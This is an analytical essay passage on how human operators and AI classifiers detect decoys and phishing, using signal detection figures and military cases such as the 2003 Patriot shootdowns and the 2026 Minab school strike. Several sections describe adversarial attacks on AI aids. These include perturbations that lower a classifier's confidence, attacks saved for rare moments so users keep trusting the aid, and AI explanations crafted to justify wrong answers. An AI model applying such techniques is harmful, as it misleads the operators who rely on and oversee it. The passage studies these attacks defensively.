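The first rule gives the same result as using the classifier alone, because the classifier's 95% is always higher than the operator's 90%. The second catches the 8 decoys that the operator recognised but misses the 12 that fooled them both. The third also catches those 12, but only because this operator is hesitant about every decoy. The people who judged phishing emails were about as confident when fooled as when right, so the third rule would do little better than the second with operators like them.

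### What disagreement can detect

When two judges disagree on a question with only two possible answers, exactly one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one, so it calls for a second look instead of a vote.

None of the studies above used disagreement between the person and the classifier to trigger a second review, but Ha and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how well it would have worked. In about 130 judgments of altered images, Hive made 17 mistakes and the expert made 20. The two working as a team made 10, which must include any mistake that both made. If these figures come from the same images, Hive and the expert disagreed on between 17 and 37 of them. Sending those to a perfectly accurate reviewer would have left at most 10 mistakes, and only two or three if Hive's mistakes and the expert's were unrelated. The reviewer would have had to check between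 an eighth and a little over a quarter of all the images. A real reviewer would also make mistakes, since the disputed images are probably harder than average.

Liu and colleagues tested the more usual trigger, in which the classifier passes an image to a person when its own confidence is low. With a threshold of about 60%, this raised the accuracy of their classifiers by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. The best available second classifier, used in place of the person, added only 1.1 to 2.4 points, even though it was usually more accurate than the person. If the rule had always picked whichever of the two answers was right, a person would have added 7 to 11 points. So the person often had the right answer on images that weren't passed to them. On some of these images the classifier was confident and wrong, and disagreement between the two would have flagged them.

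That advantage requires more labour, because a person must judge every image to find disagreements, whereas under the confidence rule a person sees only the images that the classifier passes on. The person also has to answer before seeing the classifier's label, because operators tend to defer to a machine's advice. A second classifier could do the checking with less human labour, but classifiers mostly make the same mistakes.

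Disagreement between a person and a classifier should be most useful for detecting patterns designed to fool that particular classifier. The altered digits in Zhou and Firestone's experiment had changed a network's answer, but people in the research that produced them still read the original digits. An operator who checked such an image would have contradicted the network at once. An inflatable decoy with the right outline and colour misleads people and machines through the same features, so both are likely to give the same wrong answer with confidence.

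## Whether more suspicion means better detection

In the invented set of 100 images, sending every doubtful launcher for a second look caught all 20 decoys, but only because the operator hesitated over each decoy. A commander who therefore wants more hesitant operators might warn them about decoys or train them to spot decoys. The warnings or training may make operators better at telling decoys from launchers (a higher sensitivity, or d′), or may only make them more willing to raise the alarm (a lower criterion).

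### What a warning changes

Suppose an operator looks at 1,000 contacts (objects detected by a sensor), of which 10 are decoys and the rest are real launchers. The operator flags 70% of the decoys as fake, but also 10% of the launchers. That makes 106 flagged contacts, of which 7 are decoys. Headquarters then warns that the enemy is using decoys. The operator now flags 85% of the decoys, but also 22% of the launchers. That makes about 226 flagged contacts, of which 8 or 9 are decoys.

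$$d'_{\text{before}} = z(0.70) - z(0.10) \approx 1.8, \qquad d'_{\text{after}} = z(0.85) - z(0.22) \approx 1.8$$

The operator has become warier but no better at telling decoys from launchers. The last row of the table shows the result if training had instead taught the operator a real flaw in the enemy's decoys while false alarms stayed at 10%.

| | Decoys flagged | Launchers flagged | Share of flags that are decoys | d′ | Criterion |
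|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 7 | 99 | 6.6% | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| After the warning | 8.5 | 218 | 3.8% | 1.8 | −0.13 |
| After learning a real flaw | 8.5 | 99 | 7.9% | 2.3 | 0.12 |

The warning and the training catch the same number of decoys, so a test that contains only decoys can't tell them apart.

A lower criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a paper on objects that people fail to notice, describes the criterion as flexible, so observers can adjust it to the payoffs for hits and false alarms. Here, the warning adds about 79 false alarms for each extra decoy detected, so it is worthwhile only if missing a decoy does more than about 79 times as much harm as flagging a launcher.

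### What phishing training changes

The clearest evidence comes from studies of emails, because researchers can easily mix fake and genuine ones. *Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026) tested 106 younger and 108 older adults, who judged 24 emails before an exercise and 24 new ones afterwards. Half of each set were scams. One group read a list of common signs of a scam, such as a wrong address or a sense of urgency. An interactive group read the list, typed out the signs from memory and then clicked on the suspicious parts of three scam emails. A control group only rated how relevant those three emails were to them. The table shows results before and after the exercise.

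| Group | Scams recognised | Genuine emails called scams | Criterion | Average confidence (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 70% → 67% | 35% → 37% | −0.09 → −0.08 | 7.09 → 7.08 |
| Read the signs | 74% → 80% | 40% → 46% | −0.19 → −0.40 | 6.81 → 7.30 |
| Interactive | 70% → 81% | 41% → 54% | −0.16 → −0.52 | 7.25 → 7.68 |

Sensitivity didn't change reliably in any group. The interactive group looks successful in the first column of results, but its average rates imply a d′ of about 0.75 before training and 0.78 after, and its overall accuracy fell by about a percentage point. After training, its members misjudged more than half of the genuine emails as scams.

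Both trained groups also became more confident but no better at the task. Their confidence became misleading on genuine emails. Before training, when members of the interactive group were one standard deviation surer than usual about a genuine email, their odds of being right were about 20% higher. After training, their odds were about 19% lower, probably because people had become surer whenever they answered "scam". In the lie-detection experiments, people were surest when they believed someone, so they made their confident mistakes on lies rather than on genuine messages, as they did here.

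Alberts and colleagues nonetheless think the extra caution is useful. They compare it to airport screening, where a false alarm takes only the time to search a bag, while a missed weapon could kill people. That is a fair defence for email, but it depends on false alarms doing little harm. The judgments also came straight after the exercise, so they don't show how long the caution lasts.

Other phishing studies also suggest that caution doesn't make up for poor detection. *Quantifying phishing susceptibility for detection and behavior decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) found that people behaved cautiously but remained vulnerable because they had limited ability to detect phishing. In *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?*, a study of training by voice assistant, participants in every group were too suspicious of genuine messages. One participant rejected an email from a mayor's office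 because phishers often pose as authorities.

Di Nocera, Arciulo and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Suspicion*, tracked the eyes of 30 people as they judged 106 emails. Sensitivity (d′) was similar from person to person, but the criterion varied widely. People who knew more about cybersecurity caught more phishing emails, but their d′ was no higher. Before correctly identifying a phishing email, people looked widely and evenly over it, but before a false alarm their gaze clustered in fewer places. That pattern would fit people seizing on one odd detail, as the art experts did with the misplaced shadow, but the study can't show whether the narrow search or the wrong answer came first.

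In larger samples, people do seem to differ in sensitivity. Kleitman and colleagues found that their 150 students had separate, consistent tendencies to miss phishing emails and to reject genuine ones. If the students had differed only in their criterion, those who missed the fewest phishing emails would have rejected the most genuine ones. Intelligence and confidence during the task helped explain accuracy on both kinds of email, while knowledge of phishing helped explain accuracy only on the phishing emails.

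### Training that may raise sensitivity

Help Net Security's *AI might be the answer for better phishing resilience* (2025) reports the best counter-example, training that a language model wrote for each user. The model explained a phishing scenario and the steps for defending against it, and set short exercises. Afterwards, people's recall (the hit rate) and precision (the share of flagged emails that really are phishing) both improved. A lower criterion alone would raise recall but reduce precision, as it did for the invented operator, whose precision fell from 6.6% to 3.8%. When both rise on comparable tests, people have probably become better at telling phishing from legitimate email.

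*The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in the Recognition of Phishing Emails* reports that people who were better at using cues detected phishing better, which supports the idea that detection depends on recognising specific features. It compared people who already differed in skill, so it doesn't prove that teaching cues would work. When Alberts and colleagues taught cues, participants became more cautious but no better at detection, perhaps because urgency and requests to click a link also appear in genuine emails. Teaching a cue raises sensitivity only if the cue is more common in fakes than in real items and the observer doesn't already notice it. For decoys, one such cue might be how a dummy's canvas cools after sunset.

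Results from workplace training are discouraging. Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short* describes an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a San Diego hospital system, in which annual courses and simulated phishing emails reduced phishing rates by only 1.7%. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a similar failure in a large-scale reproduction. A phishing rate alone doesn't show whether sensitivity or criterion changed, but such a small reduction suggests that training had little effect on either.

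It is also unclear how well laboratory scores predict what people do elsewhere. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, compared people's detection scores with records from their home computers and found no link between the scores and malicious software, web addresses or files. This is a weak test, because computers pick up such files in many ways. Still, an army that used classroom scores to choose its decoy-spotters would be assuming that those scores predict performance in the field.

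### When to withhold judgment

Whether caution pays depends on the cost of holding back compared with the cost of a wrong action. Suppose that a right action costs nothing, a wrong one costs $L$ and withholding costs $W$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, acting costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Withholding is better when

$$(1-p)L > W, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{W}{L}$$

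If wasting a missile is five times as bad as waiting for a second image, the threshold for firing is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. The rule is the same whether a person or a program estimates $p$, but it works only if their stated confidence matches their accuracy.

The target-recognition program in the Air Force test reported 90% confidence when it was right perhaps 25% of the time. With a loss of 5 for a wrong action and 1 for withholding, it would act at 90% confidence because the expected loss would be only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 per contact. At 25% accuracy, the average loss from acting would actually be 0.75 × 5 = 3.75.

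People can be overconfident too. In the phishing experiments in *Better Beware* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2019), people who were 90% to 99% sure were right about 70% of the time.

| Judge | Stated confidence | Share right | Expected loss from acting | Actual loss from acting | Loss from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force program | 90% | 25% | 0.5 | 3.75 | 1 |
| Phishing readers, when nearly sure | about 95% | 70% | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1 |
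| Invented underconfident classifier | 60% | 95% | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |

The program and the readers act when they shouldn't, and the underconfident classifier fails to act when it should. Under these penalties, the program's mistake is the worst, but all three result from miscalibration.

The rule also works only if confidence has some resolution, meaning that it tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. In the invented set of 100 images, the classifier gave every answer 95% confidence, so it would act on all of them, make 20 mistakes and lose 100. Withholding on every image would also lose 100. The operator would act on the 80 images rated at 90%, make 4 mistakes, withhold on the other 20 and lose 40 in total.

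The threshold falls as waiting becomes more harmful. If waiting does half as much harm as a wrong action, the threshold is 50%, and if it does four-fifths as much, the threshold is 20%. A crew that kept using the 80% threshold from a quiet week would then wait far too often.

### When decoys are rare

Under this rule, the operator with 1,000 contacts should have fired even at flagged contacts. Of the 106 contacts flagged before the warning, 99 were launchers, so a flagged contact had a 93% chance of being real. After the warning, the chance was 96%. Both figures are above the 80% threshold, so holding fire on flagged contacts would have been worse than ignoring the flags.

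The next table gives the total loss for different numbers of decoys, if withholding adds 1 per contact, whether the contact is a decoy or a launcher, and each missile fired at a decoy adds 5.

| Decoys among 1,000 contacts | Fire at everything | Hold back on flags, original criterion | Hold back on flags, after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 121 | 234 |
| 100 | 500 | 310 | 358 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 730 | 634 |

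Under these assumptions, the original operator's flags are worth acting on only if there are more than about 34 decoys. The warning helps only if there are more than about 167, or about one contact in six.

With 10 decoys, an operator could do better by holding back only on the most suspicious contacts. With a d′ of 1.8 and the best possible criterion, the operator would hold back on five or six contacts, about two of them decoys, and the total loss would fall from 50 to 46. The improvement is small because the operator isn't sensitive enough to find 10 decoys among 990 launchers.

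This problem is hard to see in most laboratory tests because they contain so many fakes. Alberts and colleagues made half of their emails scams. Di Nocera and colleagues used 32 phishing emails out of 106 to make the inbox more realistic, but that is still a far higher share than most people receive. The warning lowers the hypothetical operator's accuracy from 90% to 78% when 10 of the 1,000 contacts are decoys, but it would raise accuracy from 80% to 81.5% if half of them were.

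Telling people how common fakes are may not improve detection. In their 2016 experiments, Canfield and colleagues varied whether they told participants what proportion of the emails were phishing, and this made no difference to performance.

Engineers can correct a classifier directly. Suppose that a calibrated classifier learned from images in which 20% of the objects were decoys, and it gives a contact a 50% chance of being a decoy. If only 1% of the objects in a valley are decoys, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the new odds of a decoy divided by the old ones:

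$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{1/99}{1/4} = \frac{4}{99}$$

The chance falls to about 4% if the decoys look like those in the training images and somebody knows the local proportion, which the enemy controls and can change overnight.

### How suspicion spreads in a crew

Operators seldom work alone, and one person's doubts affect the others. In the Air Force-funded experiment on group discussion, suspicion rose most in groups with a planted doubter. Calhoun and colleagues explain that the researchers were testing group polarisation, the tendency of a group to move further in the direction its members already lean. The researchers also predicted that a single doubter would cause a "contagion of suspicion", which would not be expected from most research on polarisation.

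An invented crew of three shows how suspicion can spread without improving detection. Each member flags 70% of decoys and 10% of launchers, and their mistakes are unrelated. The crew flags a contact if at least two members do. When members vote separately, the crew catches about 78% of the decoys and flags 2.8% of the launchers, or 28 of 990. Its combined d′ is 2.7, compared with 1.8 for one member.

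Suppose a doubter persuades all three to adopt the warned operator's criterion, but they still vote separately. They catch 94% of the decoys but also flag about 123 launchers, and d′ is still 2.7. If everyone instead adopts one member's view, the crew does no better than a single operator, and d′ falls back to 1.8. The crew's advantage comes from having separate judgments, so members should record their answers before they talk. Real crews gain less than this example suggests, since a good decoy tends to fool everyone.

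The same research programme planned studies more closely related to detection. One would have tested whether people prone to suspicion catch more phishing attacks, with and without training, but it was postponed because the Air Force Academy had other priorities. Another was to use the suspicion questionnaire to predict how suspicious people become when they look at reconnaissance photographs. Like the group experiment, it was meant to measure suspicion instead of accuracy.

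### What an enemy gains from doubt

Because a warning can do more harm than good, an enemy may want to provoke one by letting its opponent find a few crude decoys. If troops find 10 and headquarters warns every operator, the example above implies that operators will flag another 119 real launchers as decoys per 1,000 contacts.

False alarms take up analysts' time. At ten minutes per contact, checking the 106 contacts flagged before the warning takes about 18 hours, and checking the 226 flagged after it takes about 38. If analysts have time for only 100 checks and choose at random among the flagged contacts, they will find 6 or 7 decoys before the warning but only about 4 after it. In that case, the extra suspicion makes analysts miss more decoys, unless operators also report which contacts they doubt most.

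Delay itself helps the enemy. If the risk that launchers escape raises the average loss from waiting from 1 to 4, the withholding threshold falls from 80% to 20%, and the crew should fire at anything with a better than one-in-five chance of being real. It will then waste missiles on most decoys. Fast-moving launchers therefore also make the enemy's decoys more effective, because stopping to check them gives real launchers time to escape.

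The harm is greater if operators dismiss what they doubt. If the warned operator dismissed every flagged contact, 218 of the 990 launchers would escape attack, compared with 99 before the warning. An enemy could encourage such dismissals, as the rejected email from the mayor's office shows. Operators who learn that the enemy leaves dummies in the open may ignore a real launcher parked there.

An attack that lowers a classifier's confidence can have the same effect. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident about real launchers and right 95% of the time, so acting on its answers leads to an average loss of 0.25 per launcher. Dang and colleagues' strongest attack, on models that classify linked items, lowered confidence by an average of 36 points without changing any label. A drop of that size would take this classifier to 59%, below the 80% threshold, and withholding would lead to a loss of 1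 per launcher. The enemy would gain 0.75 for each launcher it disguises this way and 4 for each decoy that draws a missile instead of a second look. With 990 launchers and 10 decoys, it would gain about 740 in total by making the classifier doubt the launchers, and 40 by making it falsely certain that the decoys are launchers.

If every disagreement between an operator and a classifier gets a second look, the enemy could delay an attack on a real launcher by fooling only the classifier. A pattern that makes the classifier reject the launcher would cause a disagreement even if the operator recognised the launcher at once.

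## Whether operators stay suspicious under workload and beside a confident machine

Reviewing every disagreement between an operator and a classifier helps only if the operator still judges independently after hours beside a machine that is usually right. Workload could weaken that independence, because wondering who might have arranged a scene takes attention. A confident machine could too, because accepting its answer is easier than checking it. Experiments have tested both effects, mostly on students and members of the public. The evidence about soldiers comes largely from accidents, after which investigators had to work out what the operators had believed.

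### The convoy experiment

The most direct test of workload is an experiment in the 2017 Air Force report by Calhoun and colleagues. A team at Wright State University had 261 undergraduates direct a military convoy through a city. In each trial, a map showed three routes, the sites of earlier roadside bombs and the areas of recent hostile activity. Figures below the map gave each route's length, traffic, road quality and fuel needs. A computer adviser then recommended a route, aloud and in writing. The student chose a route and immediately learned whether the choice was "best", "pass" or "fail".

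During training, the researchers warned every student that enemy agents might have hacked the adviser. Each student then did two practice trials and six that counted. The adviser always recommended the best route to some students and the worst route to others. For a third group, it recommended the best route twice, a middling one twice and the worst twice.

The researchers also varied the workload. Some students had as long as they liked, while others had 15 seconds per trial, had to calculate the fuel by hand, or faced both demands. Each student filled in the 20-statement suspicion scale only once, because the researchers feared that asking repeatedly would arouse suspicion. One statement read, "I felt like I was intentionally being misled by the Automated Route Management System".

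Suspicion generally fell as workload rose, which the process model of suspicion predicts because it treats suspicion as mental work. But the effect was small, with workload accounting for about 3% of the variation in suspicion between students. Busy students reported searching less for other explanations, but they were about as uncertain as the rest. The report is inconsistent about whether they were also less inclined to suspect malice, with no significant effect in the results section but one described in the discussion. If the results section is right, busy students still thought an enemy might have tampered with the adviser but gave the possibility less thought.

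The quality of the advice mattered somewhat more, accounting for about 5% of the variation in overall suspicion and 11% of the variation in perceived malice. The researchers had expected mixed advice to arouse the most suspicion, because an adviser that is sometimes right leaves people most uncertain. Instead, suspicion was highest when the advice was always bad, lowest when it was always good, and in between when it was mixed. An enemy who hacked such an adviser would therefore arouse less suspicion by leaving most of its advice unchanged.

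The researchers also predicted that a heavy workload would leave everyone equally unsuspicious and blunt the reaction to bad advice, but neither happened. They suggest that suspicion may take less mental effort than the model assumes, or that students under pressure neglected the fuel calculations. Students who were more trusting by nature were a little less suspicious (correlations between −0.15 and −0.21).

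The scale measured feelings of suspicion, but a student could feel suspicious and still follow the advice, and nobody measured whether suspicious students rejected more of the bad recommendations. Judging by the reported statistics, the quality of the advice accounted for about 5% of the variation in students' scores, so the adviser evidently influenced some choices despite the warning. The participants were psychology students doing an unfamiliar task for course credit. They also found out after every choice how good the advice had been, an advantage missile crews rarely have.

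### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence. It can lead an operator to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to measure how readily people change their answers on a military task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and decided at random whether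 each recommendation was right.

Participants changed 23% of their answers. They changed more on harder images, and slightly more when the adviser was described as well tested. Switching also depended on people's background in AI (their knowledge, familiarity and experience). In a model controlling for other factors, people with the least background switched 20% of the time when an AI advised them, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

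The curve is real but weak, since all the measured factors together explained only about 2% of the differences in switching. Switching is also not the same as automation bias, because half of the advice was right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them had little skill of their own to rely on.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. The main test used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. The cadets changed a right answer to match wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the survey group did so in 9.0%.

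Those percentages understate the problem, because only about half of the rounds contained wrong advice. In the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives a rate of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but so may other factors. They volunteered for the study, took part three years after the public did, and were much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against the public's 52%.

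Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people discount good advice more readily than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is probably too high. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer and there was nothing to reject. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of reliance on AI advice, avoids this problem by counting only cases in which the user and the AI initially disagreed.

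The cadets' trust also depended on how the adviser was labeled. They changed 8.5% of their answers when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Testing is a good reason to trust a system outside the laboratory, but in the experiment the label did not indicate whether a given recommendation was right. A classifier's test record also stays the same when it meets a new kind of decoy, so operators who trust it for that record will trust it about the decoy too.

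Reliable machines make it harder for operators to stay suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. To see why, suppose an aid is wrong about one contact in 200 and a proper check takes a minute. Checking all 400 contacts in a shift would take nearly seven hours and catch about two mistakes. An operator who checks nothing would be right about 398 times, and each success would make checking seem more like a waste of time.

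### When the aid displays its confidence or comes under attack

A displayed confidence score could tell operators which answers to check, and two studies support this. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that users of a breast cancer aid trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer over the diagnosis when it showed low confidence. The paper also cites work in which pilots who saw an aid's confidence change in real time were less likely to follow it blindly. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence made people's reliance on it better match whether it was right.

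These benefits depend on the confidence score being lower when the machine is wrong. But the machine may give a good decoy a score of 95%, and displaying that score discourages the operator from checking when a check is most needed.

Operators might learn to correct for a machine that overstates its confidence. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that people have to notice over many cases how often the AI is right at each stated confidence level, then change how much they rely on it. Suppose operators see a classifier make 3 mistakes in 10 cases where it reported 95% confidence. A well-calibrated classifier would make at least that many only about 1% of the time, so ten cases can be enough to expose the overconfidence. But operators must learn the outcome of each case, and missile crews often don't.

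An attacker can also attack rarely, so that operators see few mistakes to learn from. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against teams of people and AI, argues that because trust follows performance, frequent attacks make users stop relying on the aid, and the attacker can then no longer influence them. The paper bases this on earlier research on trust and doesn't test it on an attacked aid, but the convoy experiment is consistent with it, since steady bad advice aroused the most suspicion. An enemy who can corrupt a targeting aid therefore has reason to save the attack for one important moment.

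Explanations can also mislead operators. *When AI Persuades* (2026) sets up an attack in which an AI justifies a wrong answer using the same template as its explanations of right ones. The attack succeeds to the extent that people trust the wrong answer, so the explanation must be plausible but need not be true. A targeting aid that mistook a dummy for a launcher could justify its answer by correctly listing the dummy's outline, wheels and tube.

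Seeing the machine's confidence may also change how confident operators feel. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examines whether people's confidence in their own answers moves toward the AI's. If it does, an operator who reports 85% after seeing the machine's 95% is partly repeating the machine, and a commander who treats the two as independent opinions will be too confident. Having operators record their answers before they see the machine's, as disagreement alarms require, prevents this.

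### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 22 March 2003, two days into the US-led invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. Official inquiries, as described in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired believing they were defending themselves.

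The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry blamed a combination of causes, including the way the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the autonomous operation of the batteries, and the lack of a signal from the Tornado identifying it as friendly. The Patriot crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

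The Ministry of Defence's public summary of the inquiry adds that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also says that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Withholding judgment for a few more seconds might have kept the crew from firing, even if nobody had worked out what was wrong.

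The crew believed that an enemy was attacking them, so they were not complacent, but they attributed malice to the aircraft and not to the computer's classification. The students in the convoy experiment at least had a warning that their adviser might be wrong.

Patriot crews had good reason to doubt their system's alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, against 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. As a simplified example, if each flight passed one Patriot radar once and the computer mistook only one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms. Even if it caught all nine real missiles, only 18% of its alarms would be genuine. The Army had set the batteries up for heavy missile attacks, in which an alarm would usually have been right, and the crews kept trusting the system when those attacks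 did not come.

On 2 April, another Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study quoted by Brookings, the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". This is a clearer case of automation bias than the Tornado shootdown, because the operator apparently had information that he didn't examine.

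John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the Army study these incidents, concluded that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it fails. The Army has since required crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. But crews may still engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically, and usually do. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the same mistake would still place an aircraft among the targets that get the least human checking.

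Operators can also go wrong by distrusting a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Both the Vincennes crew and the Patriot crew thought they were under attack. Telling operators to be more suspicious of the computer would not have saved the airliner, though it might have saved the Tornado.

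### Published accuracy figures for Maven

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence to help American forces find and choose targets. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people using Maven performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With a smaller staff, fewer people can notice something odd.

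News articles often repeat that Maven identifies targets correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy falls below 30% in bad conditions such as snow. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives the figure of roughly 60%. All three figures appear to come from Bloomberg's reporting in early 2024 on the 18th Airborne Corps, where the task was recognising tanks, so they are a press account of a military unit's results rather than a published test.

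The Maven figures, as usually quoted, omit the number of images, the false-alarm rate and Maven's stated confidence, which someone studying operators' doubt would most want to know. If 60% is the share of tanks that Maven recognised, it is a hit rate, and a system could miss four tanks in ten and still almost never mistake a truck for one. Without Maven's stated confidence, the figures can't show whether it was overconfident, unlike the Air Force test in which a program was right 25% of the time at 90% confidence. They also predate the system that American forces used in 2026 by about two years.

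If the figures are roughly right, an analyst who is right 84% of the time alone would be right 60% of the time by deferring to Maven on every answer, and less than 30% of the time in snow. The drop in snow is an out-of-distribution problem that a person can anticipate from the weather.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In September, Bloomberg reported the findings of an internal Pentagon inquiry, as described by officials involved in it. According to that account, relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the strike killed 123 children. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total death toll at more than 150.

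The main error was in the American target database, which still listed the building as a military site. The land had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* describes satellite images that show walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the compound by 2017, and brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings by 2018.

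An American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019. But according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst's software had no link to the database that planners used to choose targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

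The New York Times reported that the planners' imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the walls and the football pitch had appeared. Even the old pictures might therefore have shown a school to anyone checking for one.

According to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, the inquiry also found that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. They also pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If rechecking each target took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which about 63 analysts could cover in one eight-hour shift. A large military could find that many people, so the lack of time was partly a lack of staff and planning. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered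 as a career over two decades.

Maven's part in the strike is disputed. The officials said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If so, the staff made an error of omission by treating the absence of a warning as evidence that the data were sound. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Palantir has since built tools that recheck intelligence for inconsistencies.

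It is also uncertain whether software picked the school. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school on its own. Central Command's commander has said people made the final targeting decisions. In March, Livingstone also quoted former officials who blamed people, not AI. Maven's 60% accuracy isn't relevant here, because nothing suggests the software misread an image of the school. It seems to have passed on a wrong label that people had left in a database.

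Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. Vetting is an optional step in American targeting rules, in which staff test whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The Pentagon hasn't published its full inquiry, so these details come from officials who spoke to reporters. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike. The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The United States denies the mission's claims, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale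 Imagery*.

Minab matters for the claim that people notice when something is wrong, although it wasn't a case of deception, since no enemy had disguised anything there. An analyst noticed the problem seven years in advance, looked into it and wrote it down, but the doubt never reached anyone who could take the building off the list.

### The case for narrow uses

Defenders of military AI argue that such failures come from how people organise their work around the software. They say operators are well able to second-guess a system with a narrow task, such as marking possible vehicles in a picture, because they can see the picture, know what a vehicle looks like, and still decide whether to fire.

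The cadet experiment is the best evidence for this. Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets gave in to about one wrong recommendation in twelve, on a narrow task where the identifying features were visible. They found no sign that future officers are especially prone to defer to AI, which some scholars had feared. They also cite research suggesting that the best designs against automation bias get users to verify the machine's output themselves.

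Defenders can also point to ways to give operators more time. Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 study of the Patriot, argues that forces can risk moving an uncrewed aircraft closer, since no one dies if it is lost, and wait for a better view before firing. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare sites with public maps and flag odd ones for a person to review. Such a check might have flagged the school, and it wouldn't need a program that can model an enemy's intentions.

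A narrow task doesn't guarantee that the operator has anything to check the machine's answer against. The Patriot had a narrow task, sorting objects in the sky into a few categories. But the Tornado's crew sent no identifying signal, the battery had no direct link to headquarters, and most of what the operators knew came from the machine whose answer they needed to question. Similarly, Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds of their experiment because nobody could tell whether the advice was right with one feature hidden. Narrow use makes second-guessing possible only when the operator can see the evidence, and a good decoy is built so that the visible evidence supports the machine's answer.

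### Time, independent information and authority to stop

The cases differ in how much time the operators had, whether they had information that didn't come from the machine, and whether a person with doubts could stop or delay the attack.

| Case | Time | Independent information | Power to stop | Result |
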